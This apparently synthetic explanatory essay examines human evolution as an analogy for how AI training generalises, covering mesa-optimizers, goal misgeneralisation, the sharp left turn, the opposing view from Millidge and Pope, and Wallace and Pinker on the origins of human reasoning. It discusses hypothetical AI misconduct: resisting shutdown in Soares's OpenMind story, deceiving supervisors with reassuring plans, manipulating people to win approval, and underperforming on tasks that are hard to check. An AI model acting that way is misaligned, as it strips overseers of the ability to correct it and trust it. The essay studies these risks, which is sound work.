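# Human evolution as an analogy for how AI systems generalise beyond their training

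## What the analogy says and what it is used to show

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat human evolution as a guide to the systems they build. Human brains took shape long ago, while people lived in small groups by hunting and gathering, and skill at orbital mechanics did not help anyone leave more descendants. Yet people with those brains used physics and engineering to land on the Moon in 1969, and used the chemistry of hormones to develop the contraceptive pill, which women in many countries began taking in the same decade.

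Proponents of the evolution analogy argue that natural selection shaped human minds to solve the problems of foragers, yet those minds can also build rockets and decide not to reproduce. Training an AI system on one set of tasks might likewise produce a system that does well at very different tasks and pursues goals its developers never intended. Critics answer that natural selection and AI training differ too much for the comparison to support this conclusion. Judging between these views requires knowing what each process does.

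### Selection and training

Natural selection happens without a designer whenever three conditions hold. The biologist Richard Lewontin set them out, and *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) restates them: individuals in a population vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit some of that difference. The traits of successful reproducers then become more common from one generation to the next.

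Success here means inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives, compared with others in the population. Relatives count because they carry some of the same gene variants. A woman who helps her full sister raise two extra children spreads, on average, as many copies of her own genes as she would by having one more child herself.

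AI training starts from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Developers choose a loss function, which scores how bad the network's output is. An algorithm named gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

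w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L(w) for the loss, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this update many times, and nobody writes the program that ends up inside the network.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, by applying gradient descent in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, and the loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually follows. In the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, the network attempts a task, such as writing software or answering a question. A scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

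Selection and training both respond only to what happens in the situations that arise while they run. This limitation can cause trouble under distribution shift, when a system acts in situations that differ from those in which it took shape. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary agent in a maze. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in training every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot favour one over the other. If the agent is later put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the blue doors, get lost altogether, or navigate to the red objects as skilfully as before.

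Skilled navigation to the red objects would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system still acts competently after a distribution shift but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Redness is a proxy here because it accompanied the rewarded outcome in the original setting but may not do so later. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition in the same sense.

The analogy pairs the elements of the two processes like this:

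| In human evolution | In AI | Do critics dispute the pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, mostly by gradient descent | Yes |
| The ancestral environment | The training data and training tasks | Yes |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective (loss or reward) | Less than the others |
| Human motives, such as hunger or love of one's children | The AI system's goals, if it has any | Yes |
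| Modern life | Deployment, the system's use after training | Yes |

In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, and a human being corresponds to a trained network that itself learns or plans. Natural selection and gradient descent are outer processes, and they shape the inner learners. Several critics reject this mapping more or less entirely. Steven Byrnes, for example, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that human evolution is not a great analogy for advanced AI.

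Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection as they compete with one another, which Boudry and Friederich dispute. This argument is separate from the evolution analogy, which concerns what training puts inside a single system.

### Where the analogy comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the evolutionary half of the analogy in two blog posts of November 2007, neither of which discusses AI. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a line by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They argue that an organism carries out its inherited adaptations and does not work out what would best spread its genes. Natural selection cannot adjust one person's behaviour to fit a particular situation, but leaves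 behind traits that worked for ancestors.

Yudkowsky uses taste as his example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and vital, so people who liked them left more descendants and the preference spread. In rich countries today, the same taste buds steer people towards ice cream, although the additional calories now harm them. Taste buds do this indirectly, as sensors connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry. They make a person want more of whatever they have just eaten, such as chocolate, and the person then plans how to get more.

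Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection had not produced minds that care about fitness itself. Part of his answer is that a mind trying to maximise its fitness would have done badly without understanding the causes of reproductive success. Nobody had that knowledge, as the idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old.

Yudkowsky also appeals to the order in which traits evolved. Long before any animal could reason across many domains, brains learned from reward signals tied to events that an animal could act on at once and that went along with reproduction in the long run. An animal can eat an apple because it tastes good, without foreseeing that the sugar will become fat, that the fat will last through the winter, and that survival will allow it to mate in spring. When human ancestors acquired more general reasoning, they used it to obtain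 the rewards their brains already responded to, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a single goal. Scott Alexander gives an everyday example in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Yudkowsky's account is a reconstruction, and he offers no evidence for it from fossils or living animals, but it explains how a capable reasoner could end up with many separate desires and no interest in fitness.

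Hubinger and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning and gave it technical terms. They first distinguish what something is good for from what it aims at. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A neural network, however, might search through possible plans, score each by some internal standard, and choose the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as a counterpart to "meta") and the algorithm that produced it the base optimizer.

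The outer training process and the trained network each have their own objective. The base objective is the criterion by which the outer process selects among possible networks, and programmers specify it. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the trained network selects among its possible outputs. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which results from whatever happened to produce good performance in training. Once training has ended, the network's choices no longer depend on the base objective. In the human case, fitness is the base objective and people's actual motives are the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

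Why would an outer process ever produce something that searches for itself? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own way of acting. The outer process has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate solutions in half. It can use these bits to tune behaviour in advance, and then each kind of situation gets only a share. It can also spend f(x) of them on a learner that does x bits of searching on the spot, whenever a situation comes up. The total applied to each situation is then:

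(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that the outer process ends up with whatever x makes this sum largest. To use invented figures, suppose P is 1,000 bits and a learner that does 50 bits of searching uses up 600 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits, while the learner gives each 90 (a 40-bit share of the remaining 400, plus its own 50), so tuning wins. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the learner gives 54. Varied surroundings therefore favour inner learners, which is how Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference between plants, with their fairly simple built-in responses, and humans. They admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. The assumption that situations have nothing in common is especially strong, since tuning for one situation often helps with another.

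Hubinger and colleagues give another reason that does not depend on variety. Writing down every turn of one long maze takes more space than writing down a general method for solving mazes. If the outer process favours compact solutions, it may find the general method even when training uses only one maze, and the resulting system can then solve new mazes. In 2019 this was all theory, without experimental examples, and they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

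### Four claims in one analogy

The people who developed the contraceptive pill applied human reasoning to a problem no forager had faced, and they applied it against the outcome that selection had favoured. Selection favoured a desire for sex because sex produced offspring, and the pill separates the two. Fertility data would be needed to show how far contraception has actually lowered anyone's fitness. Rocket engineering illustrates only the reuse of reasoning on a new problem, because designing engines does not stop anyone from having children.

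The example of rockets supports what one can call the transfer claim, that abilities selected on some tasks can work on very different ones. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the Moon landing did not require generations of "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers".

The example of contraception adds the divergence claim, that agents need not want what selection or training favoured. This claim does not follow from transfer. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes a creature that reasons as broadly as a human but cares only about fitness. It eats because it has concluded that it needs food to reproduce, and it has no interest in sex with birth control. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle. A reader who believes that developers can instil exactly the goal they reward can therefore expect AI systems to have very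 broad abilities without divergence.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion from the analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu summarise it in their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI system will do once it has gained power. This claim of unpredictability goes further than divergence, because a goal can diverge from the intended one in a way that developers foresee. For example, a developer who suspected that the maze agent was chasing redness could put some blue doors in the training mazes.

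The asymmetry claim is that capabilities hold up better than intended goals when circumstances change. One can accept divergence and still doubt this. A maze agent with slightly wrong goals might lose its skills just as badly in an unfamiliar setting and bump into walls, which would make it useless but the failure easy to notice. Supporters of the analogy worry about a system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues raised this as a possibility, writing that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", but did not say it was the usual outcome.

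The suddenness claim is that capabilities spread to new domains in a fast jump. A person could accept the asymmetry claim but expect the spread to take decades, with time to study each failure in a weak system before anyone builds a strong one. A person could also expect a fast jump in capabilities and think that good goals would survive it. Soares holds all four claims, and he uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's capabilities generalise widely and its alignment does not.

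Of the four claims, the human case supports transfer and divergence better than asymmetry and suddenness. Transfer and divergence are claims about what can happen, so one clear example is strong evidence for them. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny. Asymmetry and suddenness are claims about what tends to happen, and the human species is only one case. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional 2024 dialogue about AI risk, defends the comparison because human evolution is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". That is a good reason to study the example, but a single case cannot show how often goals fail to carry over when abilities do. Anyone who expects this of AI systems needs to identify a mechanism that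 would operate in trained networks as well as in human evolution.

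## Why capabilities might generalise further than goals

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI far more capable than people, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning the match between what the system pursues and what its developers intend. He reasons that a false belief leads to failed predictions, which push a learner towards the truth, whereas a wrong goal that fits every training case produces no such failures. Soares published his own version of the argument the same year and reached the same conclusion.

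### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on goals

Yudkowsky first argues that AI systems will face a large distribution shift, because developers cannot let a system try to kill its operators, look at the result and then train the behaviour away. He therefore expects them to train it in safe settings and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Its abilities have to carry over as well, since it would be impractical to run a million failed attempts at a hard engineering project just to produce training data. He also counts an increase in intelligence as a distribution shift, because a more intelligent system has options that a less intelligent one never considered.

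Beliefs should survive such a shift well. Questions about what the surroundings are like, or which actions have which effects, have only one or a few right answers. When a network predicts wrongly, gradient descent corrects it, and the correction tends to fit with what the network already predicts correctly. Yudkowsky describes this as "reality hits back". Goals have no single right answer in this sense. Many different goals can earn full reward on the same training cases, and an agent with one of them may never find fault with it, however long it reflects.

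Yudkowsky also claims that complicated thinking machinery works because of a fairly simple core structure, which would explain how minds shaped by foraging could also get people to the Moon. He sees no equally simple core of alignment for gradient descent to find. The maze with red doors shows that several goals can fit the same training, but it is a conjecture that intelligence has a simple core and that good goals lack a simple description. A critic could answer that "do what the developers mean" is a simple enough description, at least for a system that already understands the developers.

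Soares describes the same contrast using the image of an attractor well, which is like a bowl where balls roll to the bottom wherever they are released. Many training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so systems with different training end up reasoning in roughly the same way. Soares writes that the well has a free parameter, which is whatever the system is trying to achieve. An accurate model of the world and a good method of planning will serve almost any goal, so becoming a better reasoner does not move a system towards the goal its developers had in mind.

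He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities extend far beyond its training, much as humans learned to build rockets without evolution selecting for rocket engineering. The system still resists wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with everything. But it is no longer willing to let the staff shut it down, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving most goals it might have. Yudkowsky compares training this kind of restraint to teaching a system that has mastered addition that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but he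 expects it to fail on new ones.

Soares's main evidence comes from humans. Early humans could not have worked out how eating or sex affected their fitness. People can now understand the connection, but they did not start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects people to resist anyone who tries to take away their pleasure in good meals. He also says that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their appetites with calculations about fitness.

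This history is a weaker warning than the story of OpenMind. Human appetites stayed roughly the same while the available options changed, whereas OpenMind's system loses restraints it used to have because its own reasoning undermines them. The invention of condoms is not evidence for that kind of loss.

### A worked example

Some invented figures show how an agent can keep its competence and stop being useful. Suppose an agent plays a game with many mazes, and in any new maze it reaches whatever target it is pursuing 95% of the time. Its developers want it to reach doors, but it has learned to pursue red things. In every training maze the red thing is a door. In new mazes this is true only 30% of the time, and in the other 70% the agent never reaches a door by accident. Its success rates in new mazes are then:

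Reaching its own target: 95%

Reaching a door: 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

Someone who watched only how skilfully the agent moved would see nothing wrong. Greater skill would hardly help, because even if the agent reached its target 99% of the time, it would reach a door in only 29.7% of new mazes. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun have failed in a similar way.

During training, an agent that pursues redness earns exactly as much reward as one that pursues doors. If the developers change the training mazes so that the red thing is not a door in 5% of them, the agent that pursues doors still succeeds 95% of the time. The agent that pursues redness now earns the reward only when the red thing is a door, so its success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Gradient descent can act on this difference of 4.75 percentage points.

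A wrong goal therefore escapes correction only if it coincides with the intended one in all or nearly all of the training cases. If the two differed in one maze out of 10,000, the agent's success rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which could be indistinguishable from random variation in the reward. A loss of skill is much easier to detect. An agent whose success rate fell from 95% to 85% would lose about a tenth of its reward whichever goal it had, with the losses spread across all the mazes. Training can correct navigation in any maze, but it can correct the goal only in mazes that separate doors from the colour red, which someone has to think to build.

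The reward can also be wrong. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, as Yudkowsky points out, and a network that learns to get high ratings from them will learn the mistakes too. If the raters in this example wrongly reward red objects in the 5% of mazes where the goals differ, the 4.75 points count against the agent that seeks doors.

### Why flawed skills recover

*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, builds on this last point. General abilities lower almost any loss, so training produces them even when developers make mistakes. A developer who meant to train a network on weather data but loaded Spanish Wikipedia would still get a network that knew more than before. Mistakes are more likely to stop a system from learning good values. If the raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training favours a flattering system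 over a sincere one.

The essay also considers what happens to a flaw after training. Suppose a network has learned the false rule that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. When it uses one of these answers in software that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation performs badly, so the network looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm, and tries again without the rule. Now suppose the network has learned to value both kindness and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but no failed calculation will show that the desire is a mistake. What it does next depends on its other values, and it might give up kindness instead. It could in principle want to have whatever values its trainers prefer, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire.

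A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but hinders them in a mathematics test, and people learn to calm themselves because they want to pass. They make no similar effort to realign their sexual desires with reproduction.

This contrast is weaker where tests are slow or missing. A faulty bridge model can fail within seconds, while a macroeconomic theory may go decades without being clearly confirmed or refuted. Byrnes answers a version of this objection in which a cynic says that fields without quick tests, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made no real progress in fifty years. He thinks the objection is partly right but much too strong, because people can also judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Mathematicians developed their subject this way long before software could check proofs. Even so, slow feedback should hold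 back capabilities as well as goals, and the asymmetry should be largest in subjects such as engineering and programming, where mistakes show up quickly.

### How an agent changes its own circumstances

In the worked example, somebody else chose the new mazes, but Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent produces its own distribution shift. He breaks open-ended progress into generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating the results so that later ideas can build on them. Natural selection does this with inherited variations, and science does it with theories. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though they had received no new data.

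A process that lacks any of these ingredients soon stalls. If it generates ideas without selecting among them, it fills up with nonsense, and if it cannot keep its results, it has to start over each time. Byrnes judged in 2025 that publicly available AI models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake mid-task, but it could not remove the mistaken belief from its permanent knowledge, as a person can, or as scientists do when they rewrite a textbook. He acknowledged that unreleased models might already be starting to develop the missing parts.

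An agent with all three ingredients makes discoveries, builds things with them, and then faces choices that did not exist when its motives took shape. Nobody in the ancestral environment could choose between ice cream and a video game. Byrnes explains the asymmetry by arguing that the method of discovery kept working through all these changes because it works in any orderly universe, and for both seventeenth-century physics and twenty-first-century biotechnology. An agent can use experiments to test whether its beliefs are true, but not whether its goals are good.

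Small separations can also add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a proxy and the intended goal coincide in every case at first, and that each round of discoveries separates them in a tenth of the cases where they still coincide. After twelve rounds, they would coincide in only 28% of cases. Byrnes compares AI developers with Ev, a fictional designer of humans, and expects the developers to meet such surprises.

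Writers disagree about how fast this would happen in AI. Yudkowsky places the introduction of farming some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human rise, and he thinks people's behaviour still served fitness fairly well at that point. In his account, a great deal of technology, including contraception, then arrived in one burst and ended many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness. Soares points out that humans with machines far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Pope, an AI researcher who wrote a long reply to Soares, credits this jump to culture and doubts that AI will repeat it. Byrnes objects that Pope explains only how people generate and pass on ideas, leaving out selection and accumulation. But Byrnes, who takes the asymmetry claim seriously, would still bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps one lasting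 a couple of years.

### Ice cream, sucralose and prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument for general readers in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that natural selection gave people a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for energy itself, and they later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. AI developers likewise cannot directly insert a wish to help people, so they reward outputs that people approve of. A system with more power than it had in training might discover that it could get more approval by drugging people until they express happiness. It might also have acquired a stranger preference, whose satisfaction is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

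In the chapter's ice cream example, imaginary aliens know that human ancestors needed fat, sugar and salt. They might predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and fail to predict ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes a tasting in which a blogger served rendered bear fat this way to other writers. Of the six who filled in a survey, two rated it above ice cream, three rated it below, and one gave both full marks. The tasters were few and had volunteered, so their scores don't show what the public would prefer. But the aliens might have been right about what people can enjoy and wrong only about what shops would sell. A commenter pointed out that cows are easy to farm and bears are not, which the aliens could also have worked out. Others replied that such explanations are easy only in hindsight.

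The exchange distinguishes predicting which proxy a system will pursue from predicting what will best satisfy that proxy, while the ice cream example combines the two. Developers may be able to foresee that a system will pursue something like human approval without knowing which bizarre situation would provide the most of it. Knowing the proxy would still let them add training cases to counter it, like the blue doors in the maze.

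In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument would apply equally to human descendants. They will also change, through culture and selection, and nobody can predict exactly what they will want. If they are divided into a small "us" and a large "them", the same reasoning implies that "they" will kill "us". Hanson therefore doubts the premises. He thinks a mind's training allows some predictions about what it will later want, and that people may have a long time to react to AI behaviour and reward what they like. He also expects joy and happiness to be common among possible minds, while the book treats them as rare. When some readers objected that AI will change faster, he answered that culture also changes quickly, and that speed should be measured by the events creatures live through rather than by the clock.

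One reply beneath Hanson's post compares values to an engine's blueprint. Random changes will almost certainly ruin it, but engineers who understand engines can alter it safely, and beings who care about happiness can likewise try to create others who care about it. The argument then applies only to changes that nobody steers, so it defeats Hanson's objection only if AI training is more like random alteration than engineering. The book is very pessimistic about training, and in a passage Hanson quotes it describes an AI's mature preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The argument from feedback does not support so strong a claim, because training acts against a wrong goal wherever the training cases expose it.

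Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's theory offers no testable prediction. Soares had already faced this charge in 2022. He admitted that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, since they have already seen most of the early evidence he expects. He also refused to count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence either way. He wrote that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think a chimpanzee with an enhanced mind would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to remove its own hunger once it understood fitness.

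Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. So might AI systems passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, although he could only hope to recognise those thresholds when he saw them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to affect what he works on. None of this gives critics a date or a measurement to check, so the complaint is fair when applied to his forecast of a sudden break. The argument from feedback is easier to test, because researchers can train an agent on cases where two goals coincide and then see which one it pursues in cases where they differ.

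### The case that goals generalise further

Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He reasons that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so a system's understanding of what people value should generalise further than its skills. He started from a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a network's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the first network then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalises better than the network producing the answers.

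Millidge finds support for this in engineering practice. Developers often make a reward model by attaching a small component to a large language model, and it works well even though they seldom put serious effort into training it. Language models also seem to judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do. He expects this because people love to discuss their values and the training text is full of those discussions. In computer science, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.

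He sees the same gap in human life. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Adults mostly struggle because they do not know what they want or cannot achieve it, and only rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. Caution is also simpler for values than for skills. An agent unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and avoid it, but one unsure how to build something has to explore in just the right way to succeed.

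Pope takes a similar view. He argues that an agent that learns without outside help must be better at recognising its good outputs than at producing them, since it has to score its own attempts and train on the best. Byrnes illustrates the shared view by saying that he does not know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. In the worked example, a person who could not solve any of the mazes could still tell a door from a red box and mark the agent's mistake.

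The comparison with proofs is limited, because proof-checking software applies a fixed definition of validity that its programmers gave it, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether training gives a system the intended definition of a good outcome. A test that is easy to apply will still give wrong verdicts if it uses the wrong definition. The evidence from childhood has a similar limit. Children judge new situations confidently, but by their own wants rather than by fitness, as Soares would expect.

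Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI could understand human values, but they doubt that this understanding would control what it does, since many people understand evolutionary fitness and ignore it. Millidge thinks it is trivial to make a planning system plan for a particular goal, but he concedes that he does not fully understand how developers can instil values in the part of an agent that responds from training without planning. He also warns that an agent powerful enough to optimise directly against a weaker reward model may find outcomes that the model scores highly by mistake. AI systems may also acquire values from text less readily than he hopes, since OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about aligned behaviour made little difference to one model in realistic tests.

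### What each side assumes about supervision

Much of the disagreement comes from different pictures of what happens after training. Millidge and Pope, as Byrnes reads them, imagine an AI that keeps receiving human feedback, checks with people when unsure, and otherwise acts cautiously. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose plans depend on facts its supervisors do not know, so they cannot work out the consequences by reading the plans. This AI may also understand its situation well enough to show them whatever will reassure them. He thinks researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited attempts, but he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone.

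In the invented figures for repeated discovery, the proxy and the intended goal would never drift far apart if people examined the new options and corrected the agent after every round. If nobody looked until the twelfth round, the two would disagree in most cases, and the agent would already have twelve rounds of discoveries to use.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts current models on the safer side of this divide, because people can still understand what the models do by reviewing it directly. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems seem to barely try when a task is very hard to check, especially in conceptual work and writing. If that impression is right, behaviour already gets worse where supervision is weak. The apparent lack of effort could also be a lack of skill, since tasks that are hard to check are hard to train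 on.

Byrnes accepts that human feedback can keep a system on course while people take part in every step, as they mostly did when he wrote. But he thinks developers will eventually build systems that generate, select and accumulate ideas without people. He leaves open whether good motives would survive in such a system, calling the prospect neither fine by default nor doomed. He would want to know how the system had learned to make discoveries.

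He also doubts that following human preferences would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs any benefit. An AI that deferred to those governments would help with the research. If it tried to talk them out of it instead, it would need a source of good judgement other than their preferences, and it could use the same persuasive skill to convince them of something false.

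## How reasoning shaped by foraging came to do science

Supporters and critics of the evolution analogy mostly agree that human abilities carried over from foraging to mathematics and rocketry. They agree less about how this happened, and the explanation affects what the analogy can mean for AI. Every human brain may have had the necessary abilities from the start, needing only to apply them to a new subject, or most of the ability may have come from knowledge that people built up over thousands of years and taught to one another.

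### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to believe that it could not have produced the human brain. He first said so at the end of *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species*, an unsigned review of April 1869, and gave the full argument a year later in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*.

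Wallace reasoned that selection favours only what is useful to an organism at the time, so it cannot develop an organ for future use. From collections of skulls, he estimated that the brains of apes, of the peoples he called savages, and of Europeans stood in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. He also thought that foragers needed hardly more intelligence than animals, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough for them. Yet they had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". Nor could he see how selection could have favoured the capacity for geometry, since nobody in the distant past had any use for it. Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as farmers breed cattle for milk.

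Darwin wrote to Wallace on 14 April 1869 that he differed "grievously" from him and saw no need for an additional cause. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley published a longer answer in The Contemporary Review in 1871, in which he disputed the premise that foraging is easy. He quoted Wallace's earlier description of hunters who know every hill, stream and patch of vegetation for perhaps a hundred miles around. Huxley added that such hunters must also know the properties of plants and the habits of animals, and that they track game with reasoning that, "applied to other matters, would assure some reputation to a man of science".

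Huxley added that spare mental capacity is common in nature. He thought dogs and wolves had brains of the same size and form, yet dogs can learn things from people that no wolf needs to know. By Wallace's logic, a higher power must have prepared wolves to become dogs. Huxley also thought arithmetic was useful in bartering, where anyone who counted a little better than their neighbours would get more yams.

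The yams might explain why selection favoured counting, but they don't explain the ability to do calculus. Wallace's belief that foragers could barely think ahead was a prejudice of his time, and Huxley was right to attack it, though he partly shared it. Rejecting that belief still leaves the smaller puzzle of how the descendants of foragers can learn calculus when no forager did it.

### Reasoning about prey and plants

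In 1987, John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore proposed the theory of the cognitive niche, a modern successor to Huxley's answer. The psychologist Steven Pinker develops the theory into a direct reply to Wallace in *The cognitive niche* (2010).

The theory starts from the fact that almost all food, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey animals evolve speed and armour, and plants evolve poisons. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving, which takes many generations, but people can overcome them within a lifetime by working out causes and effects. They build traps, soak the toxins out of roots, and spread out across a landscape to drive game towards waiting hunters. Plants and prey can respond only by evolving, so they fall behind. Pinker thinks people devise these methods using intuitive theories about how objects move, what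 living things are like inside, and what other people want. Cooperation and language make the resulting knowledge more valuable, because someone who teaches a technique to a partner can still use it.

Pinker's main illustration is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live in burrows that can run for many yards and have several entrances. The hunters light a slow-burning crust from old termite nests at one entrance, fan the smoke inside, and seal the other holes when smoke rises from them. Then they listen at the ground for movement and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, a man tied a knot in the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go, and twirled it. The others heard the knot rattling and marked where the sound came from. He broke the vine off at the entrance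 and laid it along the ground to show the line of the burrow, and they reached the armadillo on the next attempt.

Using the vine as both a probe and a measuring rod showed impressive reasoning about things nobody could see. But this is only one anecdote, and Chagnon's description does not establish whether the man invented the trick or learned it from someone else. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of their knowledge and improvised the rest.

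Tracking is a better case because the structure of its reasoning can be compared with that of science. Louis Liebenberg, who worked with trackers in the Kalahari, makes the comparison in *The Art of Tracking* (1990). In easy terrain a tracker can follow one footprint to the next, but when the prints disappear on hard ground, an experienced tracker forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing and where it was going. Suppose an antelope's trail fades at midday. The tracker might guess that the animal was making for shade, pick out the nearest trees in its line of travel, and look for fresh prints on the soft ground in front of them. Finding prints supports the hypothesis and saves the tracker an hour; otherwise the tracker drops it and tries another, perhaps that the animal turned towards water.

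Liebenberg argues that trackers reason as physicists do, inferring an unseen cause from visible signs, predicting something new, and going to check. If he is right, Wallace was wrong to say that foragers had no use for scientific reasoning, and the step from foraging to science was smaller than the contrast between spears and rockets suggests. But trackers get an answer within hours, about animals they have studied since childhood, while a physicist may wait years for an experiment on something no one has ever seen. The comparison also shows only that foragers can reason this way, not that selection favoured the ability because it helped them track.

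Physics also deals with abstract quantities, such as energy, that foragers had no need to reason about. Pinker argues that people reuse their understanding of space and force to think about abstract subjects, and he finds traces of this in language. For example, we say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, and a traffic light goes from green to red. The parallel is useful because some inferences carry over. If an object has moved from X to Y, it is now at Y and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael has given a book to Lisa, she owns it now and did not before. Reasoning about force also carries over to causes in general, since both involve asking what would have happened without the push or other cause. Pinker points out that the value of a variable resembles a position in space, and that science consists largely of asking what makes variables change.

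He offers some evidence that these are more than memorised figures of speech. Children say things no adult would have taught them, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", where "behind", a word for place, replaces "after". In experiments, spatial reasoning also interferes with people's thoughts about time and possession. This evidence supports a link between spatial and abstract thought in ordinary minds. His further claim that this link made science possible rests on examples from science teaching and the history of science.

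Pinker also predicted that if selection shaped human intelligence and language, genes with large effects on them should show signs of selection. He cited FOXP2, a gene that damages speech and grammar when mutated and differs in two places between humans and the great apes. This evidence weakened when Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues, in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018), looked at a larger and more varied set of genomes and did not find the recent burst of selection that earlier researchers had reported. Selection might still have acted on the gene much earlier.

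### Old parts with new uses

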